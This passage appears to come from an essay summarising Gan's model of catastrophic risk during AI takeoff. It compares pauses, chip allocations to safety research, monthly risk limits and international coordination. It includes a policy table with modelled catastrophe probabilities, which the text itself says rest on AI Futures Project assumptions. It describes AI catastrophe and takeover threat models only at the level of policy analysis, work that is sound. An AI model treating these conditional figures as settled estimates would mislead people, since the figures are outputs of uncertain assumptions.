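Gan's example limits risk to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late, which leaves 30 months for all of takeoff. Without any safety research, just running the final model would be 57 times as risky as the limit allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the risk almost six times, which takes about 17 months even with every chip devoted to it.

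If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the 17 months become more than 30, and no rule can meet both goals. The assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that good rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, but nobody knows the true figure.

The bound of 57% is generous, because it leaves no chips for development. Gan also describes a plan that would work at 69%. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the original development path with an eighth of its chips or less and uses the rest for safety. At that productivity, the total risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. No AI company is likely to accept that willingly. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss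 to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and they lose 4.1%.

These results depend on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If it loses half its value as AI advances, Gan's plan fails even at the assumed productivity. The required productivity stays the same if the full-speed risk starts at 25% or 5% instead of 75%, but only because Gan lowers the monthly limit in proportion.

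Gan also disagrees with the AI Futures Project's preference for saving the extra time until late in takeoff. In Gan's basic example, the best time for a one-year pause is at the start, at AC, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Knowledge gained early protects every later model, and pausing is safer while the current model is weak. By month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

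The best starting point moves to month 9 if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge loses its value. Even then, waiting until month 9 lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. The case for saving the time until late in takeoff therefore depends on AIs making safety research much more than three times as productive, or on early research being of little use later.

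### What to do with the time

Slowing down helps little unless someone uses the extra time to make AI safer. Gan compares several policies for a leading country whose rival continues at full speed. The middle column assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes takeoff, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. The last column assumes that the slower country's AI remains dangerous until that country completes takeoff too.

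| Leading country's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries have to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 99% |
| One-year pause, with research chips moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| One-year pause, with all chips serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of chips for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |
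| Age limit on models used for research | 87% | 97% |

The two pauses are equally long, but the one that includes safety research is far safer. The pause that is simplest to enforce, in which every chip serves customers, wastes most of the time it gains. Anthropic's six-week delay was more useful than its two or three days suggest. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

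The last two policies are worse than a race. They slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when its AI is most dangerous, which gives a rival with weaker safety research time to reach the same level. A government that considered only its own companies could easily pick one of these policies.

The last column is the table's strongest argument for an agreement with the rival. If one country's success doesn't end the danger from the other, a domestic pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Like Gan's other results, these percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's assumptions and aren't independent estimates.

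Researchers at the Institute for Progress, writing for Noahpinion, say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, even when companies use the time well. They are especially unsure because a government could regulate badly. They would prepare the option now and decide later whether to use it. But preparing doesn't delay takeoff, so it can't gain the time that a later rule might need.

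Lifland has the opposite worry, that a year or two won't be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland expects making the risks that small to take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Under this plan, the domestic pause has to last until the two countries reach an agreement. Oliver Guest forecast that negotiating one would take about four years, and China might catch up within a year.
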